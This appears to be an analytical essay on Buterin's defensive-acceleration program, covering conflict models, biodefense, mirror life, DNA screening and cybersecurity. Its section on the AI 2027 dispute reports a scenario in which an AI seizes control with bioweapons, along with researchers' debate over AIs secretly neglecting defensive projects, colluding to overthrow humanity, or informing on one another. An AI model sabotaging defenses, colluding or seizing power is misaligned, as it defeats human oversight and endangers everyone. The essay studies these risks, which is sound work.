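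The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen is more optimistic about restraint. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), a response to Buterin's earlier essay, he pointed out that people have given up or restricted many dangerous technologies, including asbestos and CFCs, even when whole industries profited from them. Those cases are easier than the ones Buterin has in mind, because a country that secretly goes on making asbestos does not gain the power to conquer its neighbors, so the others can keep their ban. The instability argument is much stronger for technologies with military uses.

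### When order can last without an enforcer

Economists have studied a version of Buterin's claim with models of conflict. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. In his model, each participant divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them, and the result can be a stable order. But this order is fragile and may collapse into formless disorder or a hierarchy.

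Whether it lasts depends partly on how strongly extra fighting effort pays off. If sides A and B put efforts F₁ and F₂ into fighting, they divide the resources in the ratio

A's share / B's share = (F₁ / F₂)^m.

The power m is the "decisiveness" of conflict. Suppose A puts in four times as much effort as B. If m is 0.5, the ratio of their shares is the square root of 4, or 2 to 1, so A gets about 67 percent. If m is 1, the ratio is 4 to 1, and A gets 80 percent. If m is 2, the ratio is 16 to 1, and A gets about 94 percent. Trenches and machine guns made conflict less decisive on the Western Front in the First World War, where huge efforts often moved the line by only a few miles.

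Order without an enforcer needs a low m because the winner can use what it captures to fight the next round. Suppose A starts with 20 percent more resources than B, and both always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. If m is 2, the ratio of A's resources to B's grows from 1.2 to 1.44, then to 2.07, 4.3 and 18.5, so A holds about 95 percent of their combined resources after four rounds. If m is 0.5, A's lead shrinks to about 1 percent in the same time. The dividing line in this example is m = 1, above which a small advantage eventually turns one side into a ruler, much as Buterin fears.

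Hirshleifer's second condition is that incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. In a simple version, two equal sides each try to maximize their own long-run income, and each spends a fraction m / (2 − m) of its resources on fighting. That is one third when m is 0.5 and two thirds when m is 0.8. A side that needs 40 percent of its resources to feed its people can survive in the first case but not in the second, even though neither side conquers the other.

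The abundance Drexler describes would help meet this second condition, since rich societies can waste a lot on fighting without starving. But abundance alone would not lower m. That requires changing the technology of conflict, as d/acc proposes.

### Fortifications that make raiding pointless

In Hirshleifer's formula, the same kind of effort is used both to take resources and to hold them. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separated offensive weapons from fortifications. They looked for conditions under which nobody would invest in offensive weapons and all property would be fully secure.

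A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. A farmer has a harvest worth V and spends H on walls. A raider spends W on weapons, and each unit of weapons is e times as effective as a unit of walls. Suppose the raider captures this fraction of the harvest:

eW / (H + eW).

The first units spent on weapons bring in about eV / H each, so raiding is unprofitable if H is at least eV. If the harvest is worth 100 and e is 0.1, walls costing 10 are enough to deter the raider. If e is 0.5, the walls have to cost 50. If e is 1, they have to cost as much as the harvest is worth, so the farmer would gain nothing.

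Nobody in this example watches the raider or has the power to arrest him. He stays home because he would lose more by raiding than he would gain. The prospect of a loss would not stop someone who only wants to burn the harvest, so the conflict models support d/acc much more strongly against greedy rivals than against Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

### When both sides have more to spend

AI could multiply the effort available to both attackers and defenders, and it isn't obvious who would benefit. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this with simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both, increasing investment favors offense when investment is low and defense when it is high.

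As an example from cybersecurity, suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same independent chance of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
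| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker, because there are many flaws that only one side knows about. Eventually the defender finds nearly all of them, leaving little to attack. This depends on both sides having equally good tools. If the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws and the defender only 50 percent, the attacker gets in almost every time.

*d/acc* aims for the far end of this curve, but getting there could be dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) reaches a related conclusion about war between states. In its model, two states choose how many arms to hold and whether to attack. Both are best off when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few arms. They are worst off in the middle, where they need a lot of arms to deter attacks and the wars that do happen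 are large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive.

If this is right, a program that moves the world only part of the way from offense to defense could leave it worse off. The result applies less well to much of what Buterin recommends. Air filters and software patches don't require anyone to maintain an army, so they add little to the burden of arms. A war's being short is also no benefit if the weapon is a germ that kills billions.

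### Whether strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another

When Rob Wiblin interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, he raised an objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai. Dai's concern is that AI will probably speed up research in every field, and a single field in which attack has the advantage could be enough to cause extinction. The more fields there are, the more likely it is that at least one will favor attack. If each of 20 fields had an independent 90 percent chance of favoring defense, the chance that all of them would is about 12 percent.

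Buterin answered that defense-dominant domains can compensate for an offense-dominant one, so having one is not a failure in itself. Cannons made castles useless, he said, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors offense more than it did 1,000 years ago. A commenter on *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* found this hard to follow, writing that good cyberdefense does not seem to make up for weak biodefense and that physical warfare hugely favors offense if you include nuclear weapons.

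Both can be right, depending on how an attack works. Suppose an AI has to hack into a laboratory, make a germ there and then spread it, with a 50 percent chance at each step. It succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. If better software cuts its chance of hacking in to 5 percent, it succeeds only 1.25 percent of the time, even with no improvement in biodefense. Buterin made a similar point when he said that fixing cybersecurity would rule out every disaster that depends on an AI hacking something. But an attacker with a choice of routes will take the least protected one, and an attacker who already owns a laboratory can skip the hacking, so better software won't stop him.

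Biology may remain the hardest domain to protect. Wiblin suggested that defenders can change software almost at will once they find a weakness, but can't rewrite the human body in the same way. Buterin's general answer is to put machines between people and the world, such as an AI assistant that screens what its owner sees. For disease, the equivalent would be equipment that cleans the air before anyone breathes it.

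Resilience is another kind of compensation. Local food and power could save many of the people who would otherwise die in the months after a nuclear attack, though they would not intercept the missile. Such measures do little to make a ban unnecessary, because they reduce the damage without removing the reason to prevent the attack.

### Who pays for defenses that benefit everyone

An air filter in a restaurant protects the customers and everyone they would have infected later. Suppose it costs $100, saves the owner $60 and saves other people $200. It is worth buying for society but not for the owner. Economists call something a public good when it benefits many people and nobody can easily charge them for it. Nielsen points out that safety and security are often public goods that markets undersupply, and that Buterin's 2023 essay did not specify what should change.

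Buterin's account of biodefense supports the criticism. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that many useful measures were not happening, even though they would need no authoritarianism and at most $5 billion of government money. Much of the money he has helped direct to the field came by accident. In 2021, during a cryptocurrency bubble, someone gave him a large quantity of Shiba Inu tokens. He passed many of them on to a Covid relief group in India, expecting it to raise at most $25 million. It raised about $470 million, and part of that went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work against airborne disease.

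*d/acc* says more about funding. Buterin acknowledges that his commitment to openness makes funding harder, because a company cannot easily sell something that anyone may copy. One answer is quadratic funding, which adds money from a common pool to people's donations in a way that favors projects many people value. With no limit on the pool, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that gets $1 from each of 100 people therefore receives $10,000, while one that gets $100 from a single person receives only $100.

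Quadratic funding also rewards cheating. Buterin notes that two people who each donate a billion dollars to their own project could take almost the whole pool. His revised version limits how much matching money any pair of donors can attract, so an attacker with k accounts can take at most an amount proportional to k². Even when donors are honest, quadratic funding tends to favor popular, visible applications over the obscure software they depend on. In his more recent proposal, deep funding, jurors compare two projects' contributions to the same result. AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other comparisons, and the jurors' answers determine how much weight each model gets.

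These mechanisms could help pay for defenses, but they are much less suited to restraining people who cause harm. Buterin once proposed letting donors to Gitcoin Grants, a quadratic funding program, pay $1 to reduce the money going to a project they considered harmful. Many participants hated the idea. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin conceded that decentralized groups find it very hard to respond to harms, and that even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. This difficulty is important for d/acc because the program is meant to work without strong central authorities.

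Governments could pay for defenses instead, as they do for sewers. Taxes are compulsory, but collecting them is much less intrusive than watching every laboratory. Buterin also expects legal liability to push companies toward better defenses. Whoever funds this work will have to judge what counts as defensive. Buterin said that when he praises something within the Ethereum community, people tend to relabel what they were already doing, with perhaps 10 percent real change.

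### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published a scenario called AI 2027 with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, the American company OpenBrain races its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up in control. In mid-2030, the AI releases a dozen slow, silent biological weapons in major cities. A chemical spray then triggers them, and drones kill most of the survivors.

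In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted the AI 2027 scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can surely install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

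A full biological attack by an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and he did not claim that people would win such a war easily. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of at least partial failure might deter it from attacking. In the inequality p × G > C, defenses lower p and the AI's existing position raises C.

Buterin sets out three preconditions. First, local authorities that the leading AI does not control must be in charge of physical security. He thinks this could go either way, since governments might all come to rely on one contractor. Second, the leading AI must be unable to hack everyone else's defenses at once. He expects defenders to win in the long run if they have good bug-finding tools too. Third, the leading AI must not control public opinion so completely that nobody wants to prepare. To prevent this, he wants people, or at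 least politicians, officials and key programmers, to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them.

He concluded that defense should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting the wolves would require a dominant power to watch everyone. Rival states would each fear the others' attempts to become that power, a problem known as the security dilemma. A powerful AI might also take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack, whereas it would have to defeat many separate local defenses one by one.

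Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and agreed in his comments that armoring the sheep, or strengthening defenses, is better where possible. But he wrote that societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers because giving everyone body armor would not be feasible. He thinks armor will not be enough against superintelligence either, so the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned, meaning that they reliably have good aims.

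The comparison with murder shows that some threats need an enforcer, but it understates how much power that enforcer would need. Police usually catch murderers after the crime, and society survives the murders they fail to prevent. To stop a threat to everyone's life, an enforcer would have to act beforehand and almost never fail, which is how Bostrom arrived at the freedom tag.

Kokotajlo also doubted that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. In his scenario, the leading companies have already bought, merged with or crushed their competitors. He feared that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose. Even if several American companies were within three months of one another, at least one would need an aligned AI, and he expected alignment to take more than three months of extra work. He thought hack-proof infrastructure would not be enough either, because a country like France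 might keep its power grid running but would still have to defeat a robot army that the American and Chinese economies had built.

Buterin had acknowledged this point a year earlier in the 80,000 Hours interview. He explained that if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and a sudden breakthrough could let one AI take over before the others catch up. That resembles Hirshleifer's model with m above 1. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might advance, was less worried about a six-month gap. He replied to Kokotajlo that rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. He saw Buterin's argument as a reason to be happier about a world where only one company solves alignment, and as a reason not to merge all the companies into a single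 project.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, had not yet read Buterin's essay when he objected to the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. If it does, he asked, where is the AI that can talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? He added that even after Covid, governments did not shut down gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defenses. Like Buterin's complaint about air filters, these examples suggest that people may fail to build good defenses in time, but they don't show that such defenses are impossible.

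The alignment researcher Abram Demski argued that the defenses would have to come from the same AIs they were meant to stop. In the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, and they could fail to invent a technology that would prevent their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. Buterin's hopes therefore require power to be spread much more widely, and Demski doubted that more companies would achieve this. Hundreds of companies might still train their AIs on similar data with similar methods, so the AIs could share the same faults.

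Davidson replied that an AI that held back would risk exposing itself. For example, OpenBrain's employees could ask an early AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI had bad intentions, and the company could train it not to hold back. He admitted that the company probably would not go to this trouble and that it was unclear how much the test would help.

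Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily avoid suspicion by running many impressive defensive projects and neglecting only those that would stop it. People would then disagree about what the gaps meant, as they do today when OpenAI declines to adopt a governance reform. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, answered that OpenAI would respond to joint pressure from the government and most of civil society, and that a company united in distrust of its AI would have comparable influence over it. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried employees.

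The last disagreement was about whether several misaligned AIs would keep one another in check. Finnveden thought they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Davidson pointed out that any one of them could inform on the rest in return for a deal with people, whose courts and contracts make their promises believable. Finnveden favored offering such deals but doubted people would offer enough. He added that once AIs were far more intelligent than people, people probably could not tell which AIs to believe.

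Much of the dispute is therefore about whether defenders will have capable AI that they can trust before they need it. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that slower progress would leave more room for defenses, and that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward. But he believes offense generally beats defense in AI, so he wants countries to govern its development together. Buterin also wants superintelligent AI to arrive later, probably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he insists that militaries must not be exempt.

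## Defending against engineered pathogens

Buterin's claim that defenses could blunt even an AI's biological attack rests on an estimate of how much those defenses would slow an airborne disease. The usual measure of spread is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1. Defenders can therefore end an outbreak by keeping R below 1, without stopping every infection or finding the attacker.

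A simple version of R multiplies three things:

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious

Someone who meets 10 people a day, infects 5 percent of them and stays infectious for six days will infect three people, so the disease's reproduction number, R, is 3. Suppose 100 people have the disease and each round of infection takes five days. After 40 days, the latest round will include about 656,000 people if R is 3, but only 430 if R is 1.2 and 17 if R is 0.8.

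### What each defense does to transmission

Ventilation and filtration lower the chance of infection per contact by removing virus from the air. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus is roughly inversely proportional to how often the air is replaced or cleaned, so going from two air changes an hour to eight cuts it to about a quarter. Both help less when two people talk face to face, because one person's breath reaches the other before it mixes with the rest of the air.

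Germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates the virus instead of removing it. Conventional lamps can damage eyes and skin, so in occupied rooms they shine toward the ceiling and treat the air that circulates there. Far-UVC is ultraviolet light that its developers consider safe to shine directly on people, which would let it treat the air they are breathing.

Masks also reduce airborne transmission. If a mask halves both what an infected person breathes out and what others breathe in, transmission falls fourfold when everyone wears one and about 1.8-fold when half of people do.

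Early testing of individuals lets them isolate sooner, so they spend less time infecting others. In the example above, people who isolate after two days instead of six each infect one person instead of three. Testing wastewater or air can also reveal that a new disease is spreading. Broad genetic sequencing can detect an unknown virus in these samples, but Buterin points out that PCR, the standard laboratory test, cannot, because it looks for sequences that scientists have already identified. Such a warning doesn't lower R by itself, but it lets people act while there are still few cases.

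Vaccines reduce the number of people who can catch the disease. If R would otherwise be 15, a vaccine that blocks infection completely has to reach about 93 percent of people to bring R down to 1. If cleaner air has already cut R fourfold, 73 percent is enough. Slower spread also leaves more time to make the vaccine.

### Buterin's estimate and its dependence on adoption

Buterin suggests that better air quality might cut transmission 4-fold, that immediately letting infected people know they need to quarantine might cut it another 3-fold, and that even a crude boost to the immune system in the airways might cut it a further 1.5-fold. These multiply to an 18-fold reduction. He puts the total at "perhaps 10-20x" and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

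Whether it would stop measles depends on the actual size of the reduction within that range. Estimates of R for measles in a population with no immunity usually run from about 12 to 18. If R is 15, an 18-fold reduction lowers it to 0.83, but a 10-fold reduction leaves it at 1.5, and the disease keeps spreading.

The estimate also assumes that the measures reach everyone. If each reached only half of all contacts, cleaner air would leave 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/4), or 62.5 percent, of transmission. Early warning would leave 66.7 percent and immune enhancement 83.3 percent. Together they would leave 34.7 percent, a reduction of only about 2.9-fold.

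| Share of contacts each measure reaches | Combined reduction | R if it was 15 | R if it was 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 11-fold | 1.4 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 7.3-fold | 2.1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.9-fold | 5.2 | 1.04 |

Each measure would have to reach about 97 percent of contacts to stop a disease as contagious as measles, but only about 52 percent to stop one with an R of 3, roughly that of the original Covid virus.

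These calculations assume that the measures are independent, so that a contact with clean air is no more likely than any other to involve someone who has just had a test. In practice, the same well-funded offices and schools might adopt all three. If all three reach the same half of contacts and miss the other half, the combined reduction is only 1.9-fold. The reduction is even smaller if unprotected people mostly meet one another, because R among them hardly falls. The measures might also interfere with each other. For example, infected people who quarantine may spend more time with their families in homes without filters.

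Buterin doesn't assume perfect cooperation. *d/acc* describes an imaginary pandemic in 2042 in which air filtering has already greatly reduced transmission. People carry air testers, and R falls below 1 even though only 60 percent of them follow the advice to put on a mask when the tester detects the virus and to stay home if they test positive. The arithmetic is plausible. If R starts at 6, universal air cleaning could reduce it to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then cut their own transmission by two-thirds, R would fall to 0.9. Most of the reduction in this example comes from air cleaning, which protects people whether or not they are paying attention.

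An attacker could also design a disease to be harder to stop than any that exists today. If its R were 30, an 18-fold reduction would still leave it at 1.7, high enough for the disease to keep spreading.

### Air cleaning in occupied buildings

Trials in nursing homes have not found effects close to 4-fold. A British trial that ran from September 2021 to May 2024 compared 48 homes given portable air filters with 47 that had none, and included more than 1,100 residents. The researchers found no evidence that the filters reduced winter respiratory infections, antibiotic use or staff absences, according to *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

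The trial's results reflect how people used the filters more than what filters can do. Homes counted as compliant if the filters ran at least 20 percent of the time, and staff mostly kept them on the lowest setting because of the noise. One resident kept switching off the nearest filter to save electricity. Joseph Allen of Harvard and Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech, who were not involved, each calculated that the filters cleaned the air once or twice an hour, whereas the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five air changes an hour.

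A rough calculation shows that such use could achieve little. If a room already has two air changes an hour and a filter adds 1.5, the concentration of virus falls by 43 percent while the filter is on. If the filter is on a fifth of the time, average exposure falls by about 9 percent. Alastair Hay, who led the study, defended it as a realistic estimate of what filters do in care homes, given the usual difficulties there. That defense is fair, but it weakens the case for plans that rely on portable machines. Equipment built into the ventilation system would be harder to switch off.

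In *Germicidal UV light and incidence of acute respiratory infection in long-term care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet lamps aimed at the ceiling in the shared spaces of four South Australian facilities. They divided each facility into two zones of about 44 beds. The lamps were on in one zone and off in the other for six weeks at a time, then the zones swapped, so each served as its own comparison.

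ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports that the zones averaged 3.81 infections per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off. The difference of about 9 percent was too small to rule out chance. A secondary analysis that pooled all the cycles found 0.32 fewer infections per week with the lamps on. Shoubridge and Rogers emphasize this result in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (2026) and call the reduction significant. The secondary analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers added it afterward.

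Neither trial measured R. Residents could catch a virus from a visitor or in a bedroom without a lamp, and in the Australian trial people moved between the zones. Medical Dialogues' *GUV Light Shows Modest Impact on Reducing Respiratory Infections in Long-Term Care* reports that many of the infections were not confirmed by a laboratory test. Cleaning the air in every room of a city might do much more than cleaning a few lounges, since it would also reduce the number of infected visitors and staff. But the trials provide no evidence that the reduction would be 4-fold.

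The results for far-UVC look better, but they measure how much virus the light inactivates, not how many people get sick. Preliminary data in the trial record *Far-UVC Light Devices in Long-term Care Facilities to Reduce Infections (UVCinLTCs)* suggest that a permitted dose can inactivate more than 95 percent of airborne H1N1 flu virus in eight minutes. The trial randomizes sections of two care facilities to find out whether residents get fewer infections. Nix, Meeker and colleagues published its protocol in January 2024 as *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*.

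Portable filters are the most widely deployed of these technologies. Many schools, medical facilities and businesses installed them during the Covid pandemic, but the British trial suggests that the number of installed machines is not a reliable measure of protection. Researchers are still trying to establish the benefit of ultraviolet light in care homes. DecenTrialz's *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections* lists a French trial that is recruiting.

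Pathogen surveillance is harder to test in this way because a warning prevents infections only if people respond to it. In the 2042 story, wastewater monitoring and social media analysis have already stopped two potential pandemics, but the story describes what Buterin hopes for. His 3-fold figure also depends on infected people being able and willing to stay home.

### Mirror life

Buterin says his biological arguments do not cover mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Many biological molecules have mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. It would follow the same chemistry, but other organisms would have trouble recognizing it or breaking it down.

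In December 2024, a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned against creating mirror organisms. Their article in *Science* was accompanied by a 299-page technical report. Several had regarded making a mirror organism as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds while studying the risks, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that scientists were at least a decade from being able to make one and that doing so would require large investments.

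They worry that a mirror bacterium might cause severe infections in people, animals and plants before the body reacted, because immune systems identify germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It would find fewer nutrients it could use, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that it might spread anyway because it lacked predators.

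The scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. The danger is uncertain because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. British science advisers noted that a mirror organism's reversed structure might make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's Russian-language news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

Reducing R among people would not be enough against a mirror bacterium that lived in soil and water, because people could keep catching it from the environment even if no patient infected anyone else. Air filters in buildings would also not protect crops or wild animals. Buterin thinks that mirror life could not give an attacker a sudden, complete victory and that it is easier to see how people could defend against it. He may be right about the speed of an attack, but slow damage could still be irreversible.

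Kalra, Crawford and colleagues take the opposite view of defense in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (RAND Corporation, 2026). They argue that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They recommend treating countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

Their report also explains why deterrence may fail to prevent the creation of mirror life. Someone might make it as a weapon, but a scientist might also make it after rejecting the warnings or concluding that the risks were controllable. The threat of harm won't deter a scientist who expects none. This second case resembles Bostrom's Type-0 accident, except that scientists have identified the danger in advance.

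The response to mirror life so far has mostly been discussion, recommendations and funding decisions. *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, from the news aggregator Particle News, reports that more than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has declined to fund the creation of mirror organisms. In a brief presented on the United Nations University's website, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board considers the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, so a ban on living mirror cells would still allow much of the valuable research.

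The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for government action. Withholding funding may work well while the research is expensive, but it will be less effective if the cost falls. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to approach China first and to commit clearly to never making mirror life, even if it suspects that someone else is trying. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that official American documents have begun to mention mirror organisms, a sign of government interest.

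### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many biologists buy DNA that companies make to order. When a company screens an order, it compares the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. It can then fill, delay or refuse the order. Researchers who pass the checks can still buy DNA related to dangerous diseases.

Screening is partly defense and partly prohibition. Like an air filter, it lowers an attacker's chance of success, but it works by blocking particular transactions against the customer's wishes. It is much narrower than Drexler's idea of monitoring gene synthesis everywhere. It also applies to individuals, whom the Biological Weapons Convention cannot police directly because it is a treaty between states.

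Partial coverage is a bigger problem for screening than for clean air. Filters in half of all rooms would still prevent some infections, but an attacker needs only one supplier that will fill the order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out goals for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If exactly 80 percent screened and 90 percent of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would face a 72 percent chance of detection, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid detection entirely. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies that leave attackers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

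Until recently, screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was largely voluntary. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules, which take full effect in October 2027. Certified suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. New ones must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding and be barred from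 receiving more for up to five years.

These penalties work through funding, so they don't reach privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and if it does pay, it has to compete with suppliers that don't. This is the problem of paying for public goods again, and it helps explain why some large DNA companies want a law that binds everyone. According to Senator Cotton's office, Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed a Senate bill to require screening. As of mid-November, Congress had not yet acted on that bill or its House counterpart.

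*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays experts' reactions from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

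California enacted its own law on September 30, 2026, as CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026) records. The law requires makers of gene synthesis equipment and suppliers of synthetic DNA to follow a screening framework based on federal standards, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026).

Rules elsewhere vary widely. Britain published guidance in October 2024 that covers suppliers and users. France's rules on dangerous microorganisms now include synthetic DNA, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the French government has not told suppliers how to screen orders. The European Union had no fully harmonized requirement as of July 2026, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but countries do not have to adopt it.

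American rules could still influence suppliers abroad. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that conditions on access to the American market may give foreign companies a financial reason to screen. That incentive is weaker for companies with few American customers. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. The article proposes adding screening to US-China talks on AI. It considers screening a good candidate for agreement because it is relatively easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers.

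## Defending computers and public judgment

Buterin argues that in the long run cybersecurity strongly favors defense, because a developer decides when to release a program. If everyone has good bug-finding AI, the developer can run it on each new version and remove the flaws it finds before release. An attacker with the same AI will then find nothing to exploit. Many people who work on software security are less hopeful, and a common view among them is that nobody can make computers truly secure, so defenders can only fix flaws quickly as they turn up.

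He accepts that the transition could be bad, since an attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug finder would find plenty of flaws. He also expects some bugs to survive, for two reasons. Where security matters little, companies will use better tools to write more code instead of safer code. In other programs, the hard part is working out what people want. He thinks neither problem affects the systems that keep people alive, but the second might affect hospitals. A hospital wants doctors to see records instantly in an emergency and strangers never to see them, and telling the two apart takes judgment about people.

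His evidence for the trend is weak. It is a chart of falling bug rates per thousand lines of code that he took from an AI research tool, and it assumes top-quality security techniques. The argument about who moves first is stronger.

### Proofs, sandboxes and inspectable chips

Testing tries a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program meets its specification on every possible input. For example, a small function might average two whole numbers by adding them and halving the sum, on a computer that counts up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero. It works for 4 and 6. But if both inputs are 3 billion, the sum wraps around to 1,705,032,704, and the function returns 852,516,352. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, so a tester could easily miss this. Someone trying to prove that the average always lies between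 the two inputs would find the flaw, because the proof would fail at the addition.

A proof covers only what the specification states. A payment program proven to require the owner's password can still pay a thief who has talked the owner into revealing it. The proof also assumes that the chip works as its designers intended.

Sandboxing limits the damage from a flaw in a program by running the program in a compartment with only the access it needs. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed photo viewer gets the photos but not the email, unless the sandbox has a flaw too. This reduces the amount of code that has to be perfect. At one flaw per thousand lines, an application of ten million lines has 10,000 flaws, while a sandbox of 10,000 lines has about 10, so proving the sandbox correct is much more realistic than proving the application correct.

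Perfect software does not help if someone has tampered with the chip that runs it. Buterin mentions IRIS, a project that uses infrared light to look inside finished chips. For critical parts, he wants manufacturers to design the whole production process so that others can verify the result.

### The delay between finding a flaw and installing the fix

Buterin's argument works best for new code. When a program is already in use, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it and write a fix that breaks nothing else, and then every owner has to install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

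The earlier example of a program with ten flaws shows how much this delay matters. Suppose the attacker and the defender each find 99 percent of the flaws. The defender would be in a strong position if every fix took effect at once. The table shows what happens when a computer's owner installs only some of the fixes in time.

| Share of fixes the owner installs in time | Chance that the attacker gets in |
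|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 50% | More than 99% |

Even when attackers and defenders have equally good tools, defenders who patch too slowly still lose. The problem is worst with old equipment. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes energy systems that were never designed to be on the internet, and some older industrial machines cannot run modern security controls.

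### How well AI attacked networks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated company networks and asks models to take them over. The first, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover, by a model from the American company Anthropic. A month later, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a newer version of the same model, including the first success on a second network, Cooling Tower.

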